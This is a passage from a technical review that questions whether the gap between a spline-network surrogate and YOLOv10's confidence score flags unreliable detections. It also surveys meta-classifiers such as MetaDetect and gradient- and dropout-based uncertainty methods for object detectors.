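The surrogate's simple formula makes it easy to interpret but limits what it can represent. Suppose YOLOv10's confidence dropped for small people but not for small birds. The surrogate could not represent this difference. Its formula has one curve for width, one for height and one for class, so shrinking a box changes the estimate by the same amount whether the box contains a person or a bird.

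A standard KAN with the same layer sizes wouldn't have this limit. Liu and colleagues put splines on every connection, and those on the 16 connections to the output serve as the theorem's outer functions. Impraimakis and colleagues replace the outer functions with plain weights in their formula. If their software used the standard design, the formula and the seven-curve reading would only approximate the network they trained.

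### Reading the partial-dependence curves

A partial-dependence curve shows how a model's output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. With most models, the shape of the curve depends on the values chosen for the other inputs, so researchers average over many cases. But in the additive formula, changing the width affects only the width term, and the other six terms move the curve up or down without changing its shape.

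The curve for width is a weighted sum of the hidden units' width splines. In a version with two hidden units, for example, the first unit's width spline might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as width increases from 0.2 to 0.6, while the second unit's falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the units' weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.14. This increase would be the same for every box, whatever its class or score.

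Impraimakis and colleagues report the following figures for the actual surrogate:

| Input | Change in the estimate across the input's range | Monotonicity score | Mean spline activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.008 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| y | −0.025 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Width | +0.057 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Height | −0.046 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Confidence | +0.707 | 0.997 | 0.19 |
| Class index | +0.030 | −0.15 | 3.73 |
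| Scale | −0.027 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The changes in the estimate come from the partial-dependence curves. The monotonicity score appears to be a correlation, across all detections, between an input and the surrogate's output. Mean spline activation is the average absolute value of the outputs of an input's splines.

The detector's confidence score affects the estimate far more than any other input. Scores in this data ranged from 0.25 to 0.99, and the estimate rises by 0.71 across that range, so it increases almost one for one with the score.

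The width curve shows how the surrogate's estimate changes with box width when the detector's confidence is held fixed. If a narrow box and a wide box both had a score of 0.7, the surrogate's estimate would be slightly higher for the wide one. The paper interprets the curve as showing that YOLOv10 assigns higher confidence to wider objects, but the curve can't show whether it does, because YOLOv10's confidence doesn't vary along it.

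The same distinction may explain a conflict in the results for height. The paper's text describes the height curve as rising, but its table shows a fall of 0.046. The positive monotonicity score means that taller boxes tend to have higher estimates. That could happen because YOLOv10 gives taller boxes higher scores, even if height slightly lowers the estimate when the score is fixed. The text also describes scale as having a small positive effect, which disagrees with the table.

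The paper combines several measures into one influence score, which is 0.53 for class index, 0.52 for confidence and less than 0.05 for every other input. Class is also the input most strongly correlated with 15 of the 16 hidden units. The paper concludes that class and confidence dominate the surrogate's behaviour, but moving across the whole range of classes changes the estimate by only 0.03.

Large spline activations don't necessarily produce a large effect, because they can cancel when the network combines its hidden units. Seven of the 15 units correlate positively with the class index and eight negatively. The index also runs up to 79 while the other inputs stay between 0 and 1, which may inflate its activations. The figure of 0.03 seems to come from comparing the two ends of the curve, so it wouldn't reflect a rise followed by a fall. Even so, the curve is a better guide than the activation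 to what moves the estimate.

### Fidelity and run time

Impraimakis and colleagues compared the surrogate's estimates with YOLOv10's confidence on 9,098 detections. The mean absolute error was 0.011, or about one percentage point. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.015.

They also report an R² of 0.996. This compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a model that gives every box the average confidence:

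R² = 1 − Σ(confidence − estimate)² / Σ(confidence − average confidence)²

A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The reported figures imply that guessing the average would give a root mean squared error of about 0.23, about 15 times the surrogate's. The paper describes the fit as stable across most of each input's range and slightly weaker at the lowest and highest confidence scores. All of these figures measure agreement with YOLOv10, not whether its boxes are correct.

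The added run time is 41 ms, of which the spline network takes 15 ms and the caption model presumably takes most of the rest. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 ms, so the spline network alone would leave some time for the detector, but the full addition takes longer than one frame. A system that needed a decision on every frame could run the surrogate continuously and request captions only for flagged images.

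### From discrepancy to decision

The decision rule uses only Δ. The system accepts a detection if Δ is at most 0.05, marks it "review" if Δ is above 0.05 and up to 0.25, and marks it "consider" if Δ is larger. "Consider" is vague, but the paper elsewhere lists acceptance, review and "downstream risk mitigation" as uses of the method. The label may therefore mean considering a precaution, such as slowing a vehicle.

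The 0.05 limit is a little over three times the surrogate's root mean squared error, so ordinary fitting errors should rarely exceed it. The rule doesn't depend on the direction of the gap, so a detector score of 0.8 with an estimate of 0.5 gets the same label as a score of 0.5 with an estimate of 0.8, although the concern is usually overconfidence in the first case and a neglected object in the second.

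The paper applies the full system to seven scenes from COCO and the University of Bath campus. It describes three as high-quality images and four as more challenging, with occlusion, blur or clutter. The table lists the detector's confidence first and the surrogate's estimate second.

| Scene | Authors' grouping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | High quality | Close agreement |
| Police car | High quality | 0.90 and 0.90, with Δ given as 0.03 |
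| Vehicle in sand | High quality | Close agreement |
| Van | Challenging | Δ = 0.01, accept |
| Partial occlusion and blur | Challenging | 0.88 and 0.61, Δ = 0.27, consider |
| Clutter with multiple objects | Challenging | 0.42 and 0.23, Δ = 0.19, review |
| Tree stump and surrounding clutter | Challenging | 0.90 and 0.64, Δ = 0.26, consider |

The police-car figures are slightly inconsistent. Both values are given as 0.90 and Δ as 0.03, but two numbers that round to 0.90 can differ by at most 0.01. The detection would pass the 0.05 limit with either Δ.

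The rule flagged three of the four challenging scenes, and in each the surrogate's estimate was well below the detector's score. Two of the detector's scores, 0.88 and 0.90, would have passed almost any ordinary confidence threshold. The third, 0.42 for the cluttered scene, is less striking because many systems would already treat a score that low with caution. In the fourth scene, the surrogate's estimate for the van almost exactly matched the detector's score.

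### What the captions add

The captions come from BLIP (bootstrapped language-image pretraining), a model trained on images paired with text. It was trained partly to give an image and its caption similar internal representations, and to keep the image's representation far from those of other captions. To describe a new image, BLIP encodes the image and then generates a sentence piece by piece, using the image and the words it has already produced.

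A caption gives a person reviewing a flagged detection a second description of the scene. If YOLOv10 labels a dark shape as a car and the caption mentions only trees, the reviewer has a reason to look more closely. The seven numbers don't include the image, so the reviewer couldn't get that clue from them.

Impraimakis and colleagues present the caption as an aid to human review. It does not affect the surrogate's estimate, Δ or the decision rule. Because the caption describes the whole scene, it may omit a small or half-hidden object even when YOLOv10's box is correct.

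### The case for the surrogate as a warning

Impraimakis and colleagues claim that their system "accurately identifies low-trust predictions under blur, occlusion, or low texture". Their argument starts from how closely the surrogate fits YOLOv10's confidence, which a few smooth curves reproduce across thousands of detections with a typical error of 0.01 or 0.02. When the two differ by 0.19 to 0.27, the gap is roughly 13 to 18 times the root mean squared error. That is hard to dismiss as ordinary fitting error, so the detection must depart in some way from the pattern the surrogate learned.

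Across the seven scenes, the detector and surrogate agreed closely on all three high-quality images, and large gaps appeared only in scenes with occlusion, blur or clutter. The authors interpret the smooth curves as the confidence that a detection's measurable features support, so a score far above the curves has lost that support. On this interpretation, the surrogate would reveal falling reliability in cases where the detector's own score stays near 0.9.

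If this is right, the method has practical appeal. It works on a finished detector without retraining it, and needs only the image's dimensions and the boxes, classes and scores that the detector already returns. Fitting it requires no labelled mistakes, because the detector's own scores are the training target. An engineer can also inspect the seven curves to see which input lowered an estimate. But Δ only works as a warning if boxes with large gaps are wrong more often than boxes with small ones.

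## Does a gap between surrogate and detector mean the detection is unreliable?

The evidence for Δ as a warning consists of the surrogate's fidelity figures and seven example scenes. Neither compares Δ with a count of correct and wrong boxes. The tables that Impraimakis and colleagues published allow several indirect checks, which are inferences from the numbers, not results they reported. Most of these checks are evidence against reading Δ as a warning.

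### A target that is also an input

A surrogate that copied its confidence input would have a Δ of zero for every box, whether the detection was right or wrong. The trained surrogate comes close to copying it, since the slope of its confidence curve averages 0.707 / 0.735 = 0.96.

The study's saliency figures probably show the same slope. Saliency measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The study interprets its small values, such as 0.000106 for confidence, as a sign that the surrogate is stable. But dividing the slope of 0.96 by the 9,098 detections also gives 0.000106, so the software may have divided each slope by the number of detections.

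Δ is therefore the surrogate's fitting error on one box. A better fit leaves smaller gaps, and a perfect surrogate would never raise an alarm. For Δ to work as a warning, the surrogate would have to fit correct boxes well and wrong boxes badly. Training doesn't encourage this, because no label marks the wrong boxes. It could still happen by accident if wrong boxes tended to have rare combinations of size, position, class and score.

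Δ also depends only on the seven numbers. If the detector returns the same box, class and score for a car in two photographs of equal size, one sharp and one badly blurred, Δ will be identical for both. A formula can still extract useful information from those numbers, but it can't detect a difference between images that doesn't affect them.

### Image quality and the confidence score

Impraimakis and colleagues reply that image quality is already reflected in the detector's confidence, so the surrogate receives it indirectly. This is partly true. For example, the package that Henriksson and colleagues pasted over pedestrians lowered the detector's mean confidence. But Δ may hardly change even when confidence falls.

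Suppose blur lowers the detector's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50. With a slope of 0.96, the surrogate's estimate falls by about 0.385, so the gap between the two, Δ, changes by only 0.015, well below the 0.05 limit for accepting a detection. The lower confidence is itself a warning, but Δ adds no further information because the surrogate's estimate falls by almost the same amount.

If occlusion leaves the confidence unchanged, as in He's tests of Grounding DINO with distractors in front of the target, only a change in the box or class could affect the surrogate's estimate. For example, if a wall hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector might shorten its box from 0.4 to 0.2 of the image's height. But the surrogate's estimate changes by only 0.046 across the whole range of heights. If the change is roughly linear, the shorter box would move the estimate by about 0.01, and the system would probably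 still accept the detection.

The reply therefore fails in the case where a warning would be most useful, when the object is hidden and the score stays high.

### Where the surrogate fits worst

The study divides the detections by confidence into five equal-sized groups and reports the surrogate's fit in each. R² is 0.996 overall but only 0.646 in the lowest-confidence group and 0.684 in the highest. The authors attribute the poorer fit to the difficulty of modelling edge cases. From the R² values alone, a reader might conclude that the surrogate fits the detector's least certain boxes poorly, which would support using Δ as a warning.

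Most of the drop arises because R² depends on the spread of the scores, and the scores within one group have little spread. The lowest group runs from 0.250 to 0.356, a width of 0.106. Evenly spread values have a standard deviation equal to the width divided by √12, which is 0.031 here. With a root mean squared error of 0.018, R² would be

1 − (0.0183 / 0.0306)² = 0.64

The same calculation comes close to the reported value in four of the five groups:

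| Confidence scores | Root mean squared error | R² expected from even spread | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250–0.356 | 0.018 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.356–0.525 | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.525–0.718 | 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.718–0.868 | 0.015 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.868–0.985 | 0.015 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The scores in the highest group are probably bunched more closely than if they were spread evenly. The surrogate's error there is no larger than its overall error of 0.015. In the lowest group, the error is about a fifth larger, a real but small difference. University of Virginia Library's *is r squared useless* uses simulated data to show the general problem, which is that R² can be arbitrarily low even when the model is completely correct.

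The mean absolute error in each group is more informative, because it is the group's average Δ. It is 0.013 for the lowest-scoring fifth of boxes and 0.010 for the highest-scoring fifth. If YOLOv10's scores were well calibrated, about 70% of the boxes in the lowest group would be wrong, compared with fewer than 10% in the highest. Average Δ differs by only 0.003 between the two groups, even though their reliability would differ greatly.

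Other inputs affect Δ more. The average Δ is 0.005 for classes 0 to 3, which include people and cars, and about 0.014 for the rest. It is also higher for the widest fifth of boxes (0.014) than for the narrowest (0.010), although wide boxes often surround large, nearby objects that are easier to detect. Averages can hide a few extreme cases, so the largest gaps might still mark wrong boxes. But ordinary variation in Δ seems to depend more on class number and box size than on mistakes.

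### Fidelity and correctness

Researchers who study surrogate explanations usually define fidelity by how closely the surrogate matches the model, without reference to the correct answers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines it, for explanations that can simulate a model's output, as the total difference between the model's predictions and the explanation's over a set of inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) likewise computes a surrogate's accuracy against the model it imitates.

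A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still perform poorly on the model's original task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and a linear model trained directly on the costs 0.78. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a linear one.

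That experiment shows that high fidelity doesn't imply correctness. Using Δ as a warning requires a different assumption, that low fidelity implies error, and Eshbaugh's test on California house prices bears on it more directly. The network and its linear surrogate learned from the middle 80% of the income distribution. Eshbaugh then tested them on the lowest and highest 10%:

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's root mean squared error |
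|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 |

An alarm based on low fidelity would have flagged the lowest-income group, where the network was almost as accurate as usual, and missed the highest-income group, where the network's error was nearly 80% larger. In the highest-income group, the surrogate predicted prices more accurately than the network did.

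The comparison is limited evidence about YOLOv10 because it covers whole groups of homes, not single predictions, and uses a linear surrogate. It also measures fidelity with R², so a narrower spread of predictions could explain part of the drop in the lowest-income group, as in the confidence groups above. Still, the surrogate's agreement with the network clearly did not track the network's agreement with reality.

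*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about open language models used as surrogates for closed ones. Two models can agree in their predictions but rely on different parts of the input. The paper recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for. A surrogate meant to flag wrong boxes therefore needs to be tested on wrong boxes, even if its R² against the detector's scores is 0.996.

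### What happens when an input is removed

Impraimakis and colleagues also report an ablation, in which they remove one input at a time and measure the fit again. Removing confidence raises the mean absolute error from 0.011 to 0.518 and lowers R² to −5.103. Even if the surrogate couldn't work without the confidence score, that wouldn't explain a fit this poor.

A surrogate properly refitted without the confidence input could at least predict the average confidence for every box, which would give an R² of zero on the data used to fit it. Any useful information in the other six inputs would raise R² above zero. An R² of −5.1 suggests that the confidence input was blanked, for instance by setting it to zero, in a surrogate that had already learned to rely on it.

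The numbers fit this explanation well. YOLOv10's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so an R² of −5.103 implies a root mean squared error of about 0.568. If nearly all the estimates were wrong in the same direction, by 0.518 on average, the standard deviation of the errors would be

√(0.568² − 0.518²) = 0.23

That equals the spread of the confidence scores, as we'd expect if the surrogate gave almost the same estimate for every box. Shuffling the scores among the boxes would not explain the result, because with a slope of 0.96 it would give an R² of only about −0.9.

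Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why such tests mislead. Changing an input without refitting the model forces it to extrapolate to cases with little or no data nearby. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status makes it give predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) describes similar impossible records, such as people who finished high school before they were born. A YOLOv10 box with a confidence of zero would also fall outside this surrogate's data, where the lowest score is 0.25.

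Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks both made the correlated pair look more important than other features with the same true effect. One of their remedies is to remove the feature and retrain the model. For YOLOv10, this would measure how much of the confidence score can be predicted from the box's position, size and class alone, which the reported ablation does not show.

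Their criticism also covers partial-dependence curves, but it applies less to this surrogate. They prove that a fitted linear model's curves match its coefficients even when its inputs are correlated. The same reasoning covers an additive surrogate within the range of its data. If the actual network combined its inputs in a later layer, as standard KANs do, the curves for width and height would have to be read more cautiously, since large objects tend to produce boxes that are both wide and tall.

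Removing the class index had the opposite effect, reducing the mean absolute error from 0.0109 to 0.0057. The surrogate therefore reproduced YOLOv10's confidence better without the input that the authors rank as its strongest influence. If they removed the class by setting it to zero, the surrogate would have treated every box as a person, and its error would be close to the 0.0053 it already achieves for classes 0 to 3. The observed 0.0057 fits this explanation. If they instead refitted the surrogate without the class, the error may have fallen because the large, arbitrary class numbers had made the original training harder.

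Removing the class index cuts the average Δ by about half. Much of the typical gap therefore comes from the class encoding, which has no obvious connection with whether a box is right.

### Possible causes of the large gaps

The strongest evidence for Δ comes from the two scenes with gaps of 0.26 and 0.27, which are too large to be ordinary fitting error. In the data behind the fidelity figures, the squared errors of all 9,098 detections add up to about 2.08. A gap of 0.25 contributes 0.0625 to that total, so at most 33 detections, or 0.4%, could have a gap above 0.25. The limit is six among the 1,820 detections with scores above 0.868, the group both flagged boxes would belong to.

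Large gaps are therefore unlikely to be a general response to occlusion or clutter. Objects in COCO's photographs often overlap, so many of the 1,820 boxes probably surround partly hidden objects, yet the surrogate closely matched almost all of the boxes' scores. Because so few gaps were large, Δ could catch only a limited number of errors. If 5% of the boxes were wrong, the "consider" label could cover at most six of the 91 mistakes. The "review" label, which has a lower threshold, could cover more.

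The partial-dependence results make the two gaps look even stranger. Changing all six inputs other than confidence across their full ranges would move the estimate by only 0.19, even if all their effects had the same sign. A curve with a hump in the middle could have a larger effect than its end points suggest. But if the additive formula is right and the curves are fairly smooth, no ordinary box with a score of 0.88 should receive an estimate of 0.61.

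One possible cause is an input outside the range that the surrogate's splines cover. In the usual design, illustrated in *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), the fixed smooth function replaces the spline there. In a surrogate without that function, the input's contribution would fade to zero. In both cases, the estimate would no longer follow the relationship that the surrogate learned.

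The scale input is the most obvious candidate, because it seems to describe the whole photograph and never exceeds 1 in the data behind the fidelity figures. A photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels would have a scale of 5.1, and one of 4000 by 3000 pixels would have 29.3. If photographs from the Bath campus entered the system at full size, their scale would be far outside the surrogate's range. Resizing them could then shrink the gap, although the objects in them would be just as hidden.

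The software may also have compared values from different boxes, since cluttered scenes contain several detections. If YOLOv10 returned one box with a score of 0.88 and another with 0.61, and the surrogate reproduced both exactly, comparing the first box's score with the second box's estimate would still produce a gap of 0.27. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published figures for the police car don't quite match each other. Printing the score, the estimate and all seven inputs for each flagged box would show whether the values were mismatched.

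The boxes may also have been valid but unusual. A surrogate made of a few smooth curves can fit common cases well but rare combinations badly. *Understanding surrogate explanations* shows a related effect with a linear surrogate, which can approximate a complicated model closely within a small region but not everywhere. A large gap may therefore mean that the detector's scoring is too complicated for the surrogate to fit there, even though the detector itself may be accurate.

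So a large Δ can show that the surrogate doesn't describe a particular combination of the seven numbers well. This might reveal a new camera resolution, a software fault or an oddly shaped box, but there are more direct ways to find unusual inputs. Moody and Usevitch (2025), in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*, keep a histogram of each input's past values, with two extra bins for values below or above the range. They report state-of-the-art results on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark for recognising images unlike those in a classifier's training data.

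That result may not apply to seven numbers per box, because the benchmark tests classifiers that work from the image itself. Separate histograms would also miss some unusual combinations, such as a box with a width of 0.9 and a height of 0.02, where each value might be ordinary on its own. But two extra bins for the scale input would immediately reveal an out-of-range photograph, and the operator would know why the alarm had sounded.

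### The missing experiment

To find out whether Δ identifies unreliable detections, researchers would need to compare it with labelled errors under controlled conditions. They could take clear, annotated photographs and make three sets of altered versions: one that hides a known fraction of the object, one that adds different kinds of blur at measured strengths, and one that adds similar objects without covering the target. The two layouts in He's work showed why these conditions need to stay separate.

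Each detected box would then count as correct or wrong based on its class and IoU. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the ground-truth boxes include the hidden parts of objects, since that choice can make a good box count as wrong.

They could then compare three signals on the same boxes: the raw confidence score, the published surrogate's Δ, and the gap from a surrogate refitted without confidence. The refitted surrogate would estimate the usual score for a box with a given position, size and class. This removes the circularity, but the gap would have to keep its sign. If the usual score were 0.60, boxes scoring 0.90 and 0.30 would both have a Δ of 0.30, although the second is probably more likely to be wrong. The fit would also be looser, so the limits of 0.05 and 0.25 would no longer make sense.

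AUROC would measure how well each signal separates wrong boxes from correct ones. The most informative comparison would be among boxes with nearly equal confidence, such as 0.85 to 0.95, because the detector's score does little to separate them. Suppose 400 boxes fall in this band, 20 of them are wrong, and Δ flags 30. If Δ were unrelated to errors, we'd expect one or two of the flagged boxes to be wrong. If 12 were wrong, the error rate would be 40% among flagged boxes and about 2% among the other 370, so Δ would provide a lot of information that the confidence score doesn't.

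The test would need at least 13,800 boxes to find 50 gaps above 0.25 in similar data, since at most 33 of the study's 9,098 detections had a gap that large. Degraded images might produce more of these gaps. The researchers should put all versions of a photograph in the same set, either fitting or testing, because otherwise the surrogate could learn from near-copies of the test images.

Two easy controls would help explain a positive result. Resizing each photograph before the system calculates the seven inputs, while keeping the detector's image unchanged, would show whether Δ responds to image dimensions. Collecting pairs of sharp and blurred images with nearly equal inputs would show how many errors no signal based on those inputs could detect.

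If Δ separated correct detections from wrong ones within narrow confidence bands, Impraimakis and colleagues would have the evidence that their interpretation needs. If only the refitted surrogate's Δ did so, the copied confidence would probably explain why the original Δ failed. In either case, a fair test would compare Δ with a model that receives the same seven numbers and is trained directly on the correct and wrong labels. Δ is a fixed function of those numbers, so with enough data and flexibility such a model could learn whatever pattern makes Δ useful, along with patterns that Δ misses.

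## Can a model learn from a detector's outputs which boxes are wrong?

The most direct way to find wrong boxes is to train a model, called a meta-classifier, on boxes already marked as right or wrong. It learns to predict whether a box is correct, not the detector's score. It needs ground truth only for training, and at run time it uses what the detector has already computed.

The meta-classifier should learn from images that weren't used to train the detector. A detector makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images, so they would give the meta-classifier too few errors to learn from, and perhaps the wrong kinds.

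### The evidence in deleted boxes

Schubert and colleagues introduced MetaDetect, an early meta-classifier for object detectors, in 2020. Much of its extra information comes from the boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes. A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes around a real car but may propose only one around a patch of shadow. After suppression, a single box remains in both cases.

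For each returned box, MetaDetect computes 46 numbers plus the probability of every class, which makes 126 inputs with COCO's 80 classes. Some of the 46 describe the box itself, such as its edges, score, area and perimeter. Another is the number of candidates, meaning the returned box and all the boxes deleted in its favour. Most of the others are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the candidates' edges, scores, areas and perimeters, and of the deleted boxes' IoU with the returned box.

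With YOLOv3 on KITTI, the input most strongly correlated with a box's true IoU was the standard deviation of its candidates' scores, at 0.84. The correlation was 0.82 for the box's own score and 0.71 for the number of candidates. More varied scores probably go with better boxes because this test kept every box scoring above 0.01. A stray box often has no deleted duplicates, so its standard deviation is zero, while a real car tends to have both high-scoring and low-scoring boxes around it.

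#### One box, step by step

Suppose a detector returns a "car" box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, with a score of 0.80. Non-maximum suppression has deleted four other car boxes around it, with scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Together, the five boxes have a mean score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.23. If the highest-scoring deleted box has the same size as the returned box but lies 10 pixels to the right, the IoU of the two is 5,400 / 6,600 = 0.82.

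MetaDetect passes these numbers to a gradient-boosting model, which is a series of small decision trees. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. Every tree adds to or subtracts from a running total, and a fixed formula turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Here is an invented model with three one-question trees. The second box has the same score of 0.80 but no deleted duplicates.

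| Tree's question | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score above 0.5? | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Are there at least three candidates? | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Is the IoU with the best deleted box above 0.7? | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Probability that the box is correct | 0.82 | 0.27 |

The detector gave two boxes the same score, but the model would accept one and flag the other. A second, meta-regression model takes the same inputs and predicts the IoU itself, which helps when a system needs a tight box.

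MetaDetect might not work as well with YOLOv10, which does not use non-maximum suppression and may produce few overlapping candidate boxes to count. YOLOv10's training-only branch could supply them, but running it during detection would take extra computation.

### Results against the raw score

Schubert and colleagues tested MetaDetect with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on KITTI, COCO and Pascal VOC, an older set of everyday photographs. They trained the gradient-boosting models on half of the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this for ten random splits. The baseline model received only the detector's score. The table covers boxes with a score of at least 0.5, except for Faster R-CNN on KITTI, where the minimum was 0.1.

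| Detector and dataset | AUROC, score only | AUROC, MetaDetect | R² for IoU, score only | R² for IoU, MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 0.918 | 0.964 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 0.877 | 0.931 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 0.806 | 0.898 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.848 | 0.861 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

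MetaDetect beat the score in every row that Schubert and colleagues tabulated, raising AUROC by an average of 2.3 points across detectors, datasets and thresholds. The largest gain was for YOLOv3 on COCO. Given one correct and one wrong box at random, the score ranked the wrong box higher about 19% of the time, and MetaDetect did so about 10% of the time. For Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, the gain was just over one percentage point.

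The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of up to 99.93% and an R² of up to 91.78%, both from Faster R-CNN on KITTI. The minimum scores there were 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶, so the tests included many boxes that the detector had scored close to zero. The detector's score alone reached an AUROC of 99.82% and an R² of 89.30%. The researchers also warn that this detector may have overfitted its training data. The rows in the table are a better guide to what MetaDetect adds.

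These results pool all the boxes in each dataset, so they don't show how well MetaDetect works on hidden or blurred objects. Clutter in particular could cause errors, because in a dense crowd the boxes for one person can overlap a wrong box beside them and raise that box's candidate count.

### Dropout and gradients

Monte Carlo dropout is another way to estimate a detector's uncertainty. It runs an image through the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much each box and score vary. Schubert and colleagues ran YOLOv3 ten times per image this way and gave MetaDetect 20 extra inputs from those runs. The extra inputs did not help MetaDetect, whose AUROC on COCO was 0.898 with or without them. However, YOLOv3's outputs had varied little between runs, and Schubert and colleagues suggested that more dropout layers might do better.

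Later results support that suggestion. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) ran YOLOv3 with dropout 30 times per image. Adding the dropout inputs raised MetaDetect's AUROC from 0.872 to 0.909 on COCO and from 0.944 to 0.961 on Pascal VOC, but by only 0.001 on KITTI. The 2020 result therefore seems specific to one way of using dropout.

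#### Gradients as a measure of doubt

Riedlinger and colleagues mainly proposed measuring how much the detector would have to change to fit its own answer perfectly. During training, a detector compares its output with the ground truth and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change that each weight needs. At run time there is no ground truth, so the method treats the detector's own box as correct and calculates the gradient without changing any weights. A large gradient suggests an uncertain prediction.

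Suppose the detector gives "car" a probability of 0.95. With a standard classification loss, the gradient at that output is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. If the probability were 0.55, the gradient would be −0.45, nine times as large. This gradient only restates the class probability, but the gradient for each weight also depends on signals inside the network for that image, which the final output doesn't contain. The method can still miss errors, because a network that gives the wrong class a probability near 1 also produces a small gradient at that output.

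All the boxes in an image share the same weights, so a gradient for the whole image can't show which box is doubtful. The researchers instead compare each returned box only with its own candidate boxes. If the candidates place the object's edges differently, the part of the loss that measures box position grows, and the gradient usually grows with it. For YOLOv3, they calculate six gradients per box, one for each combination of three parts of the loss and two layers of the network. They describe each gradient with six numbers, such as its largest value and its length, which gives 36 inputs per box.

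In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2023) compared these inputs with several others for YOLOv3. Their ensemble consisted of five separately trained detectors, and disagreement between them indicates uncertainty.

| Inputs | AUROC, Pascal VOC | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.965 |
| MetaDetect | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
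| Gradients | 0.958 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Dropout | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.976 |
| Ensemble | 0.969 | 0.890 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect, dropout and ensemble | 0.977 | 0.911 | 0.986 |
| All of these with gradients | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.987 |

Gradients alone did about as well as MetaDetect. Adding them to all the other inputs improved results on all three datasets, though by at most 0.005, so they contain some information that the other inputs lack.

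How much these methods add depends on the detector. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, Riedlinger and colleagues found that MetaDetect raised AUROC from 0.838 to 0.913, a much larger gain than Schubert and colleagues found for the same type of detector. For Cascade R-CNN, a stronger detector, the detector's own score and MetaDetect both had an AUROC of 0.941. Gradients alone reached 0.940, and gradients combined with MetaDetect reached 0.948. A better detector may leave less for a second model to correct.

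The estimated probabilities were also better calibrated than the scores. For YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC, the calibration error was 0.040 for the score, 0.003 for MetaDetect and 0.005 for gradients.

Computing gradients takes less time than running the detector repeatedly. On one graphics processor, YOLOv3 handled 43.5 frames per second by itself, 34.8 with gradients from its last layer (about 6 ms more per frame), 31.5 with dropout and 9.2 with the ensemble. But computing gradients requires access to the detector's weights and loss function, so it can't be done for a commercial detector that returns only boxes.

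A test on KITTI images containing 1,152 pedestrians shows what such gains could mean in use. If a system could tolerate missing about 100 of the pedestrians, MetaDetect or gradients would remove nearly 100 more false positives than a threshold on the score. All the methods combined would remove about 250 more.

### Newer detectors and imperfect labels

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) tested MetaDetect on pedestrians in KITTI and measured an AUROC of 0.91 for Cascade R-CNN and 0.99 for YOLOX, a later YOLO detector. Without the AUROC of the raw scores on the same boxes, these figures don't show how much MetaDetect added. The difference between the two AUROCs may also reflect how many obviously wrong boxes each detector returned.

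Penquitt and colleagues mainly studied errors in the ground truth. They had several people search the images for pedestrians and others confirm what each box contained. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Such errors affect every meta-classifier trained on the data. If the detector finds a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, its box counts as wrong in the training data, and the meta-classifier learns to rate similar boxes as less reliable.

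Missing labels can also make a good meta-classifier look bad. Schubert and colleagues had already found boxes that MetaDetect classified as correct but that counted as false positives, with an IoU of zero, because the real objects inside them had no label. Penquitt and colleagues used such disagreements, along with two other methods, to find label errors. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors, so a second model can't replace careful labelling.

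### Which inputs help?

The spline surrogate's seven inputs might not contain enough information to recognise wrong boxes, even if we trained a new model on them to do so. Zhou and Jia (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, where they train similar models on different groups of inputs.

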